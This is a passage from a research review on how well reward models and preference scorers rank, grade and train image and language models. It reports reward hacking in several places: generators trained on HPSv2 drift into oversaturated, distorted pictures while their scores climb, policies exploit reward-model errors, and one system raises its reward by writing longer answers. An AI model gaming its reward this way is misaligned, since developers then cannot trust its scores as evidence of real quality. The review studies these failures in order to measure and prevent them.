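The team tested every trained system on two collections of inpainting tasks, BrushBench and EditBench, and scored the results with all nine scorers. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an outside judge, which scored each picture out of 40 for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for matching the prompt. They compared the trained systems with the untrained ones and with systems trained on randomly chosen pairs.

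To test the scorers as evaluators, Shen and colleagues reasoned that a reliable scorer should give a higher score to a system trained on its own choices. CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception failed, chiefly on FLUX. The table shows how far each score moved from the untrained FLUX system:

| Scorer that chose the pairs | Own score, BrushBench | Own score, EditBench | GPT-4, BrushBench | GPT-4, EditBench |
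|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | −0.011 | −0.031 | +0.007 | +0.018 |
| VQAScore | −0.006 | +0.008 | −0.081 | −0.186 |
| Perception | +0.006 | −0.016 | +0.087 | +1.045 |
| Aesthetic | +0.003 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.927 |
| UnifiedReward | +0.006 | +0.032 | +0.015 | +0.393 |
| ImageReward | +0.063 | +0.091 | +0.241 | +0.806 |
| PickScore | +0.014 | +0.012 | +0.253 | +0.121 |
| HPSv3 | +0.051 | +0.098 | +0.680 | +1.128 |
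| HPSv2 | +0.129 | +0.126 | +0.764 | +1.207 |
| Random pairs | – | – | −0.418 | −0.037 |

After training on pairs chosen by Perception, FLUX's Perception score on EditBench fell slightly, from 26.834 to 26.818, while its GPT-4 score rose from 66.979 to 68.024. Only pairs chosen by HPSv2 and HPSv3 raised the GPT-4 score on EditBench by more.

On BrushNet, CLIPScore and Perception passed on both benchmarks. VQAScore fell on BrushBench. It rose on EditBench, but training on random pairs raised it more.

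### How much the failures show

Perception passed three of its four tests and failed the other by 0.016 points. The study's inpainting systems had average Perception scores from about 19 to 27.6 on EditBench, so the shortfall is about 0.2% of that range. Aesthetic, which counted as a success, passed one of its tests by 0.003. The study gives no margin of error for these averages, and a different sample of test pictures might have changed which scorers failed.

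GPT-4's scores vary too. In a 2026 extension of the study, Shen and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.41 on BrushBench and 0.46 on EditBench for untrained FLUX. Training on random pairs, which carry no information about quality, changed the BrushBench score by 0.42. Given this variation, the FLUX system trained with CLIPScore did not measurably improve. Training on VQAScore's choices lowered the GPT-4 scores of both FLUX and BrushNet on both benchmarks, so VQAScore seems to have failed at ranking outputs as well as grading them.

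That leaves Perception on EditBench as the main example of a scorer that labels well but grades badly. Its GPT-4 gain of 1.05 points is about twice the standard deviation. But the extension lists the untrained system's average on EditBench as 67.465 instead of 66.979, which would reduce the gain to 0.56 points.

The training was also very light. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the system, was $10^{-7}$ in these runs. When the team later tuned the settings for a combination of all nine scorers, they used a rate 100 times higher for FLUX, and its GPT-4 score on BrushBench rose by 3.7 points. Scores from all three failed scorers also rose on both benchmarks. On EditBench, CLIPScore rose from 27.10 to 27.81, VQAScore from 8.01 to 8.43 and Perception from 26.83 to 27.62. The team had used these three scorers to help choose the training pairs, so the gains aren't independent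 confirmation, but they suggest that at least some of the earlier failures came from training that had barely changed FLUX.

A free prompt offset can't explain why CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception failed, because they weren't fitted to preference pairs, and any offset would have cancelled between systems given the same prompts. All the scorers trained on preference pairs passed. Shen and colleagues suggest that Perception and CLIPScore learned to match pictures with text too coarsely, and that VQAScore's single question is too simple, but they didn't test either explanation.

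The test measures how a system responds to training. A scorer passes only if its winners share some quality, the system learns that quality from a few thousand updates, and the quality shows up in pictures for new prompts. A scorer that agreed perfectly with human grades could therefore fail if the system didn't learn enough. A scorer that measured only brightness could pass, because picking the brightest of 16 pictures would probably teach a system to make brighter ones.

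### GPT-4 as the outside judge

Shen and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences with those of volunteers on 500 pairs of inpainted pictures. GPT-4 preferred the same picture as the volunteers in 86% of cases, compared with 82% for HPSv2, 80% for PickScore and Aesthetic, and 77% for ImageReward. They didn't report this figure for CLIPScore, VQAScore or Perception, although it would have tested more directly whether those three are unreliable. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that prompted vision-language judges could be up to 10% worse than trained preference scorers at predicting human choices in the PickScore and HPS datasets, so a large general model isn't necessarily a better judge than a specialised scorer.

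Thirty volunteers also compared whole systems in a blind test, with 100 pairs of pictures for each comparison. They preferred the tuned FLUX system to the untrained one in 45% of cases and called 40% ties, so the training did help. Their other choices didn't always follow GPT-4's scores. On BrushBench, GPT-4 scored the rival system HD-Painter higher than another rival, PowerPaint, by 85.0 to 78.2. But HD-Painter did worse than PowerPaint when volunteers compared each with the tuned FLUX system, losing by 62% to 15% while PowerPaint lost by 47% to 18%, with the rest ties.

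GPT-4's scores are also hard to interpret as absolute grades. The extension repeated the evaluation with Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, using the same three criteria. On EditBench, untrained BrushNet scored 57.0 out of 100 with GPT-4 and 85.1 with Qwen3-VL. Both models scored the trained system higher than the untrained one, but with a pass mark of 70, the untrained system would fail under GPT-4 and pass under Qwen3-VL.

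GPT-4's own scores also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The extension reports two results for BrushNet trained on the combined scorers with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ of 4,000. On BrushBench they agree to within 0.1 points, but on EditBench one is 61.2 and the other 72.4. That difference is more than ten times the gain from Perception's pairs, and it occurs on the benchmark where the case for Perception as a good labeller is strongest.

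### More data and brighter pictures

Shen and colleagues then tested the more promising scorers with more data, first by generating more candidates per prompt and then by using more prompts. With HPSv2 choosing the pairs, the average HPSv2, Aesthetic, ImageReward and PickScore scores all improved as the data grew, but GPT-4's scores fell markedly in the later stages. This is the study's clearest case of over-optimisation, and a developer who checked only the four public scorers would have missed it, even though three of them had played no part in choosing the pairs.

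Training with PickScore did less damage than training with HPSv2, but the team had tuned the training settings separately for each scorer. On BrushNet, the learning rate for HPSv2 was 100 times the rate for PickScore, so some of the damage may have come from the higher learning rate.

Training BrushNet on HPSv2's labels gave its pictures bright light, crowded detail and unnaturally vivid colours, while training it on PickScore's labels led to dimmer, plainer pictures. GPT-4 rated the colour at 81.3 for the HPSv2-trained version and 70.6 for the PickScore-trained one. On FLUX the gap was only 71.0 to 69.8. Before this training, BrushNet already made vibrant pictures and FLUX made plain ones, so HPSv2's bias made BrushNet worse and may have corrected a weakness in FLUX. The same bias can therefore make a scorer's labels useful for training one system and harmful for another.

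The extension traces the difference to the human choices used to train each scorer. GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each training set. In HPSv2's data, the winning pictures scored 4.1 points higher for colour than the losing ones and 3.6 points higher for composition. In PickScore's data, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. HPSv2 seems to have learned a real pattern in its data. Its training pairs also compared pictures from different generators, so vivid colour may partly have indicated the stronger generator.

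The preferred and rejected pictures in PickScore's data were almost equally colourful, so the data doesn't explain why PickScore would actively favour muted colours. Ma and colleagues even got the opposite result, excessive colour saturation, when they used PickScore to select and refine pictures over several rounds. The direction of a bias can evidently depend on the generator and the selection method as well as on the scorer.

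One possible remedy is to make colour a less useful clue during the reward model's training. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the developers trained a Bradley-Terry model on about five million votes and randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images.

### Combining the scorers

Shen and colleagues' own remedy was to let the scorers outvote one another. Each scorer ranks the 16 candidates for a prompt, and the candidates with the best and worst average rank become the pair. Average rank carries the same information as the average share of other candidates that a picture beats:

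$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\{r_m(x_i) > r_m(x_j)\}$$

Here $M$ is the number of scorers, $N$ is the number of candidates, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when scorer $m$ prefers $x_i$ to $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only ranks, so a scorer with widely spaced scores gets no extra influence.

In the light training runs, the ensemble never got the highest score from GPT-4, but it came second in three of the four tests. PickScore was best on BrushNet and HPSv2 was best on FLUX, so the ensemble would have been a good choice for a developer who didn't know in advance which scorer suited a system. With tuned settings, the ensemble raised GPT-4's BrushBench score from 79.4 to 83.1 for BrushNet and from 83.9 to 87.6 for FLUX.

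Averaging cancels opposite biases, such as those of HPSv2 and PickScore, but it keeps any bias that most of the scorers share. In the extension, Shen and colleagues concede that their plain ensemble still suffers from reward hacking. They compared it with two versions that train on how far apart the combined scores are, not just on which image won. Both did better than the plain ensemble with GPT-4 as the judge, although the plain ensemble often did better on the public scorers.

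Dropping VQAScore from the ensemble raised FLUX's GPT-4 score from 87.6 to 89.0, which supports the view that VQAScore was a poor labeller. The first study had set CLIPScore and Perception aside as unreliable evaluators, but the team gave them extra weight in its preferred version of the ensemble to offset the biases shared by the other scorers. Another version weighted each scorer by the GPT-4 score of the system trained on its choices, and reached 89.2. That result is not an independent evaluation, because GPT-4 also helped set the weights.

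### Whether gains carry over to other scores

If a gain under one scorer reflects better pictures, scores from other scorers should usually rise too. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, tested this without training the image generator. Image generators of this kind start from random noise, and some noise leads to better pictures than other noise. Kim and Mills trained small networks to predict the finished picture's score from the prompt and the noise alone. For each prompt, they drew 100 samples of noise, kept the one with the highest predicted score and generated a picture from it.

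One test used predictors of HPSv2 scores with the image generator SDXL on 100 prompts. HPSv2 scored the best predictor's picture above an ordinary one on 58 prompts, HPSv3 on 61, PickScore on 56 and ImageReward on 43. All four scored it higher on only 16 prompts. Four independent scorers with those same rates would all have scored it higher on 8 or 9, so the four share some signal, but not much.

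This is a weak test of transfer because the gain under HPSv2 was small. Even if selection had no effect, a count of 58 or more out of 100 would occur about 7% of the time. The disagreements are more informative when the right answer is obvious. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", PickScore gave its highest score to a picture with three dogs, while ImageReward ranked one of the pictures with four dogs last.

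Training the generator can produce much larger gains. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, trained a fast generator by having PickScore rank 24 candidates for each prompt, using only the order of the scores. The generator's Aesthetic and ImageReward scores rose along with its PickScore. This isn't proof of better pictures, since the public scorers also rose together in the HPSv2 scaling result. PickScore and Aesthetic are also both built on CLIP, so some of their mistakes may have the same source.

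In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning in three runs, each with a different reward: HPSv2, an object detector, and a model that checks the picture against the prompt. Each run mainly improved scores of the same type as its reward. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and Aesthetic scores but made the generator worse at including the right objects, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the object detector or the prompt checker raised those scores and lowered the aesthetic ones.

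HPSv2 would have passed Shen and colleagues' evaluator test before the collapse, because it was giving rising scores to a system trained with it. Meanwhile, the pictures were becoming oversaturated and distorted, with duplicated limbs and impossible shapes. Kao and colleagues give a similar example from HPSv3. The prompt described a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, but the picture still got a high score.

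### Checking the scores against people

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompt, in which people had marked one picture as undistorted and the other as distorted. ImageReward gave the undistorted picture the higher score in 133 pairs, and HPSv2 did so in 108, barely more than half. Aesthetic did so in 84, so it scored the distorted picture higher more often than not. The object detector gave equal scores in 143 pairs, since it still identifies a tennis racket with a bent frame as a tennis racket. Training a generator on these scores would probably do little to reduce distortions that don't lower them.

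Ma and colleagues tested scorers on broader preferences. They measured how often each one ordered a pair of images as people did, using the test set for HPSv3. They also compared each scorer's ranking of whole image generators with a ranking based on human preferences, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Scorer | Image pairs ordered correctly | Correlation with human ranking of generators |
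|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| Aesthetic | 59.9% | 0.76 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 0.94 |

CLIP did no better than chance on pairs and did poorly on generators. This is much stronger evidence that CLIPScore is a poor evaluator than a drop of 0.03 points is. Like the unchanged FLUX system, it also suggests that CLIPScore is a poor labeller, although CLIP ordered 57% to 65% of pairs correctly in three older datasets.

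Aesthetic ordered only 60% of pairs correctly, yet it ranked generators fairly well. Averaging over many prompts can cancel errors on single pictures, so a scorer may be useful for comparing systems even when its score for any one picture means little. But the generators in this test differed widely in quality, from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX. Comparing a system with a slightly improved version of itself, as in the inpainting study, is much harder. HPSv3 had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test pairs.

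These human checks all use comparisons or rankings, so they can't show whether a particular score means a picture is acceptable. Researchers sometimes treat the scores as absolute anyway. *CAST* (2026) reports that PickScore gave four strong generators averages between 0.887 and 0.907, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the average. A test that checks each requested detail had a spread of 18% to 23%. *CAST* concludes that PickScore is nearly saturated and ineffective for training strong generators.

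Expressing the spread of PickScore's scores as a percentage of their average requires a true zero, which training on comparisons doesn't supply. Suppose the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.042, or 4.7% of the average. Subtracting 0.8 from every score would raise that percentage to 42% without changing the gaps between pictures. GRPO would also divide out the size of the spread before training. The percentages don't show whether the small gaps still match people's choices, which is what matters.

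*HPSv3++* (2026) also treats a narrow spread as a warning sign. During reinforcement learning, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for pictures of the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while a new scorer's rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But the pictures were becoming more alike, so HPSv3's narrower spread may have been partly correct, and the new scorer had been explicitly trained to produce a wide one. The new scorer's accuracy on human comparisons is better evidence that it improved on HPSv3. It ordered 86.7% of pairs in the HPSv3 test set correctly, almost ten percentage points more than HPSv3 did.

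## Training experiments on text

Developers often choose a text reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, hoping a more accurate one will train a better system. Several teams have tested this by training language models with different reward models and comparing the results. Accuracy predicts the results well for best-of-N selection but poorly for reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy and reward variance

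Razin and colleagues asked what makes a reward model's scores quickly improve the system in training. They assume that every output has a true reward, and they define a reward model's accuracy as the share of same-prompt pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. On-policy accuracy uses pairs written by the policy, which is the system about to be trained. Off-policy accuracy uses pairs from elsewhere, such as other chatbots' answers in a public benchmark.

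Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures this for the outputs that the system itself tends to write:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the system. Suppose a system is equally likely to write each of four answers to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, from best to worst. It orders all six pairs correctly, and its variance is 0.000125. Another scores the same answers 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, again listed from best to worst. It orders only three of the six pairs correctly, but its variance is 0.125, a thousand times higher.

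Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes policy-gradient training slow, however accurate the reward model is. Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$, so dividing the variance by a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer.

A short calculation shows why the first updates are small. Since a prompt offset doesn't change the expected update, we can subtract the prompt's average reward $\bar r$ before computing it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

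$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] \big\rVert \le \sqrt{\text{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}$$

The second factor doesn't depend on the reward model, so when the variance is near zero, the update is too. The harder part of the proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so later updates can't grow quickly and the system stays close to its starting point for a long time. A system that has barely changed can't have improved much by any measure, so the bound applies to the true reward as well as to the score.

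Razin and colleagues don't regard rescaling the scores as a solution, even though multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. Developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of sampled outputs, so noise may dominate the estimate when the true gradient is tiny, and larger scores amplify the noise too. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

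Accuracy is still useful, but at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models provably train a system quickly and others slowly. Which reward model is better can also depend on the system. A reward model that gives a high score to only one kind of good answer can train a system that sometimes writes such answers. A system that almost never writes them gets the same low score for everything and learns almost nothing. Best-of-N selection, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

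### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned a small open language model, Pythia-2.8B, to follow instructions, and then trained it with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. They used the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward because human judgments would have been expensive. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from Pythia's own outputs. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing variances.

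| Reward model | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.940.

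The early lead didn't last, because with enough training on a learned reward model, the system began to exploit the model's errors. The true reward then levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and could fall. Systems trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting model.

These correlations come from only six reward models. A standard 95% interval around 0.834 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.98, and the interval around −0.507 includes zero. The squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow, also helps make the correlation with accuracy negative. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together, so those five can't show which one mattered. The squeezed model separates them and shows that low variance can outweigh perfect accuracy, but not how often this happens with reward models that developers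 would use.

A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama language models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model. High variance speeds up training toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, and RM-Gemma-2B's own score rose the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

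### Errors that help training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), from the same Princeton group, suggests that accuracy is even less informative. Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. Accuracy on a public benchmark predicted the gains even less well.

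Part of their explanation is that some errors speed training up. In a simplified system where every output has its own adjustable weight, policy-gradient training pushes each weight by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

so a common output gets a bigger push than a rare one with the same reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push is then about 0.016 for the best answer and 0.28 for the mediocre one, which soon crowds out everything else. Once nearly all the outputs are mediocre, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the updates almost vanish.

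A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this trap, so its score would be a less accurate grade for that answer but a better training signal. Training would make the mediocre answer slightly less likely, and the best answer would gain probability from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

They found a similar effect with rewards that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One version gave half a point for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave one point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. Half points make a more informative grade, but when one constraint started out much easier for the model, they sometimes led it to learn only that one. In those cases, rewarding only complete success could teach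 both constraints faster. When the two constraints started out about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

Shang and colleagues also devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the worse output still scores below the system's average. Training is unlikely to make such an output more probable, so the wrong order usually does little harm. The new measure typically predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4. ArmoRM's scores again served as the true reward, although the team saw similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT model as judge.

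### Ranking, teaching and grading

A score can easily be good for ranking, training or grading without being good for the others. Squeezing the scores together preserves the ranking but slows the training. Adding the same random offset to all of a prompt's scores changes neither their ranking nor the expected training update, but it makes a threshold useless for grading. A checker that correctly marks every output as acceptable or unacceptable grades well enough for a developer who needs only a pass mark. But if all 16 candidates for a prompt are acceptable, it gives them the same score, so it can't pick the best one and the reward variance is zero.

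These are constructed cases, and real reward models might still tend to be good at all three jobs or bad at all three. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far skill at ranking carries over to training. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two responses. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". About 70% of the prompts came from real chatbot conversations and hadn't appeared in other benchmarks.

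A further 102 prompts, called Ties, have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for instance, has seven. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.1 and "brown" 2.0 meets both criteria, because the lowest correct answer is 2.1 points above the wrong one and the correct answers differ by at most 0.9. If it scored "red" 9.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the correct answers would differ by up to 4.9 points, which is more than the 2.1-point gap. Training on such scores would push a system towards always answering "red".

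Ties tests the spacing of scores as well as their order. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B picked the on-topic response 96.6% of the time but scored only 67.4 on Ties. Even a perfect Ties score wouldn't give the scores a fixed reference point, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would leave the result unchanged.

### A benchmark that predicts selection better than training

Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicted results in use. For best-of-N selection, they generated 16 answers to each question in seven tests, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it selected. Chance can't explain a correlation that high across so many models, and a high correlation is expected because the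 benchmark and best-of-N selection both require the reward model to rank a good answer first.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models that performed about as well as the DPO version. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but above that level, using a reward model that ranked outputs better didn't noticeably improve the trained model.

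Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the system came from different lineages. Some reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both families descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, yet even top-scoring reward models from the Llama Instruct line often failed to improve the Tulu system. Results also dropped, though less, when the reward model had learned from different prompts from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own system's lineage instead of using the finished model.

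The plateau shows only how good each system became at its peak, because the team tried several settings and reported the best intermediate version. Two reward models could therefore look equal even if one was safe to train on for much longer.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models that share a 3-billion-parameter Llama base but use different training losses. Three of them performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but when used in PPO to train a smaller Llama model, two quickly made it worse, as judged by a separate reward model. Best-of-N picks from outputs the original model already writes, whereas PPO keeps changing the model and can lead it to outputs that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

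### Putting the trained systems before human voters

All of these PPO and RLOO experiments measured success automatically. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked it against human votes on systems trained with nine reward models.

The researchers generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of nine reward models scored the responses, and its highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a DPO pair. The rejected response came from a randomly chosen position in that model's ranking, and the positions were the same for all nine models. The researchers then trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs and put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which system was which.

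The results are Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores scaled so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The last column shows how often the reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, averaged over five tests with checkable answers.

| Reward model used for training | Elo of the trained system | 95% interval | Accuracy on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
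| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
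| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

The best system rated 38 points above the starting model, which means that voters would prefer it about 55% of the time. Five of the nine reward models produced no clear improvement, even though the team had chosen strong performers on the original RewardBench. InternLM2-20B was better than the 7-billion-parameter version at recognising correct answers, but the system trained with it rated 31 points lower than the one trained with the smaller model.

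The experiments at Princeton used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, but people may not notice a gain in those scores. Voters rated the system trained on ArmoRM's choices only 11 points above the starting model, and the two intervals overlap. A different training method might have done better with ArmoRM.

Frick and colleagues then tested which properties of the reward models best predicted the votes. The best predictor was accuracy on individual pairs of chatbot answers, judged against earlier Chatbot Arena votes. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final ratings, rising to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a system in training can exploit a weakness in any one category. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome.

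They also had each reward model rank 20 well-known chatbots and compared the ranking with people's. This tests a kind of grading, deciding which of two systems is better. How closely a reward model's ranking matched people's had almost no correlation with the quality of the system trained with it. As with the image scorers, errors on single answers can average out in a ranking of systems, but DPO trains on the individual pairs, including those the reward model got wrong.

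With nine reward models, however, the contrast between the two correlations is uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, which overlaps the interval of −0.66 to 0.66 for the correlation of zero. The strongest reward models also ranked the chatbots about equally well, which leaves little variation from which to estimate a correlation.

The success of pairwise accuracy here is consistent with its failure in the policy-gradient experiments. Squeezing a reward model's scores together without changing their order would have left its DPO pairs unchanged. Frick and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of pairs from the starting model, so the model being trained had less opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors than if its new outputs had been scored throughout training. They warn that other training methods may need different properties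 in a reward model.

### Larger reward models and judges that reason

Bigger reward models can help even when benchmark scores don't show it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters used to train the same 7-billion-parameter system. Training with the largest gave the best results on Arena Hard after a correction for style. With the smallest, the system raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall, but a reward model with a higher score didn't always produce a better system, perhaps because most of the scores were already above 90.

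Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two outputs, and their accuracy can be misleading too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability.

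Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct choices made for bad reasons. In their example, a judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. A system trained on that judge's choices could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, the reasoning behind correct choices failed this check 36.7% of the time for RRM-32B and 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Their explanation is plausible, but comparing two judges can't isolate the cause. Qwen3-14B, the more successful judge, also belonged to the same family as the system in training, and Malik and colleagues had found that a shared lineage helps.

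Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested many more combinations on creative writing. They trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that answers immediately. Each judge then repeatedly chose between two new stories from a system that was trained on those choices with DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the labels for training the smaller judges and rated the finished systems.

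Reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that answered immediately at every size, yet the judges that answered immediately produced better systems in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The system that learned from it reached an Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the system that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. Some reasoning judges also worked better when their training stopped before they reached their highest accuracy. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the system they were training.

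However, the 32-billion-parameter judge may have favoured one side. It answers immediately and was trained by the same method as the judges that came out ahead, so it may share some of their biases. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of them on stories by people, but that is little evidence of how well it judges stories written by a system after hundreds of training steps. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different judge, the results were inconclusive overall. The systems they trained, like those in the other experiments here, had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest language models.

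## Tests of scores on fixed outputs

Researchers can test a score more simply, without training the system that wrote the outputs. They score existing outputs and compare the scores with reference labels, such as human ratings or a record of which answers are correct.

These studies use two kinds of scorer. A fitted reward model learns to score from labels, usually preference pairs, which don't determine the prompt offset. A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written instructions such as "rate this answer from 0 to 100". Its scores don't come from a loss that ignores the prompt offset, so they may reflect the general level of a prompt's answers quite well. But it hasn't been trained, as a reward model has, to tell apart two answers to the same prompt.

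### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. Suppose two answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores the four answers, in the same order, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation over all four is 0.95, yet the judge scores the worse answer higher on each question.

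Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, two of them from the same model under the same instructions. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used the score between 0 and 1 that came with each released answer as the reference, treating it as a proxy for true quality.

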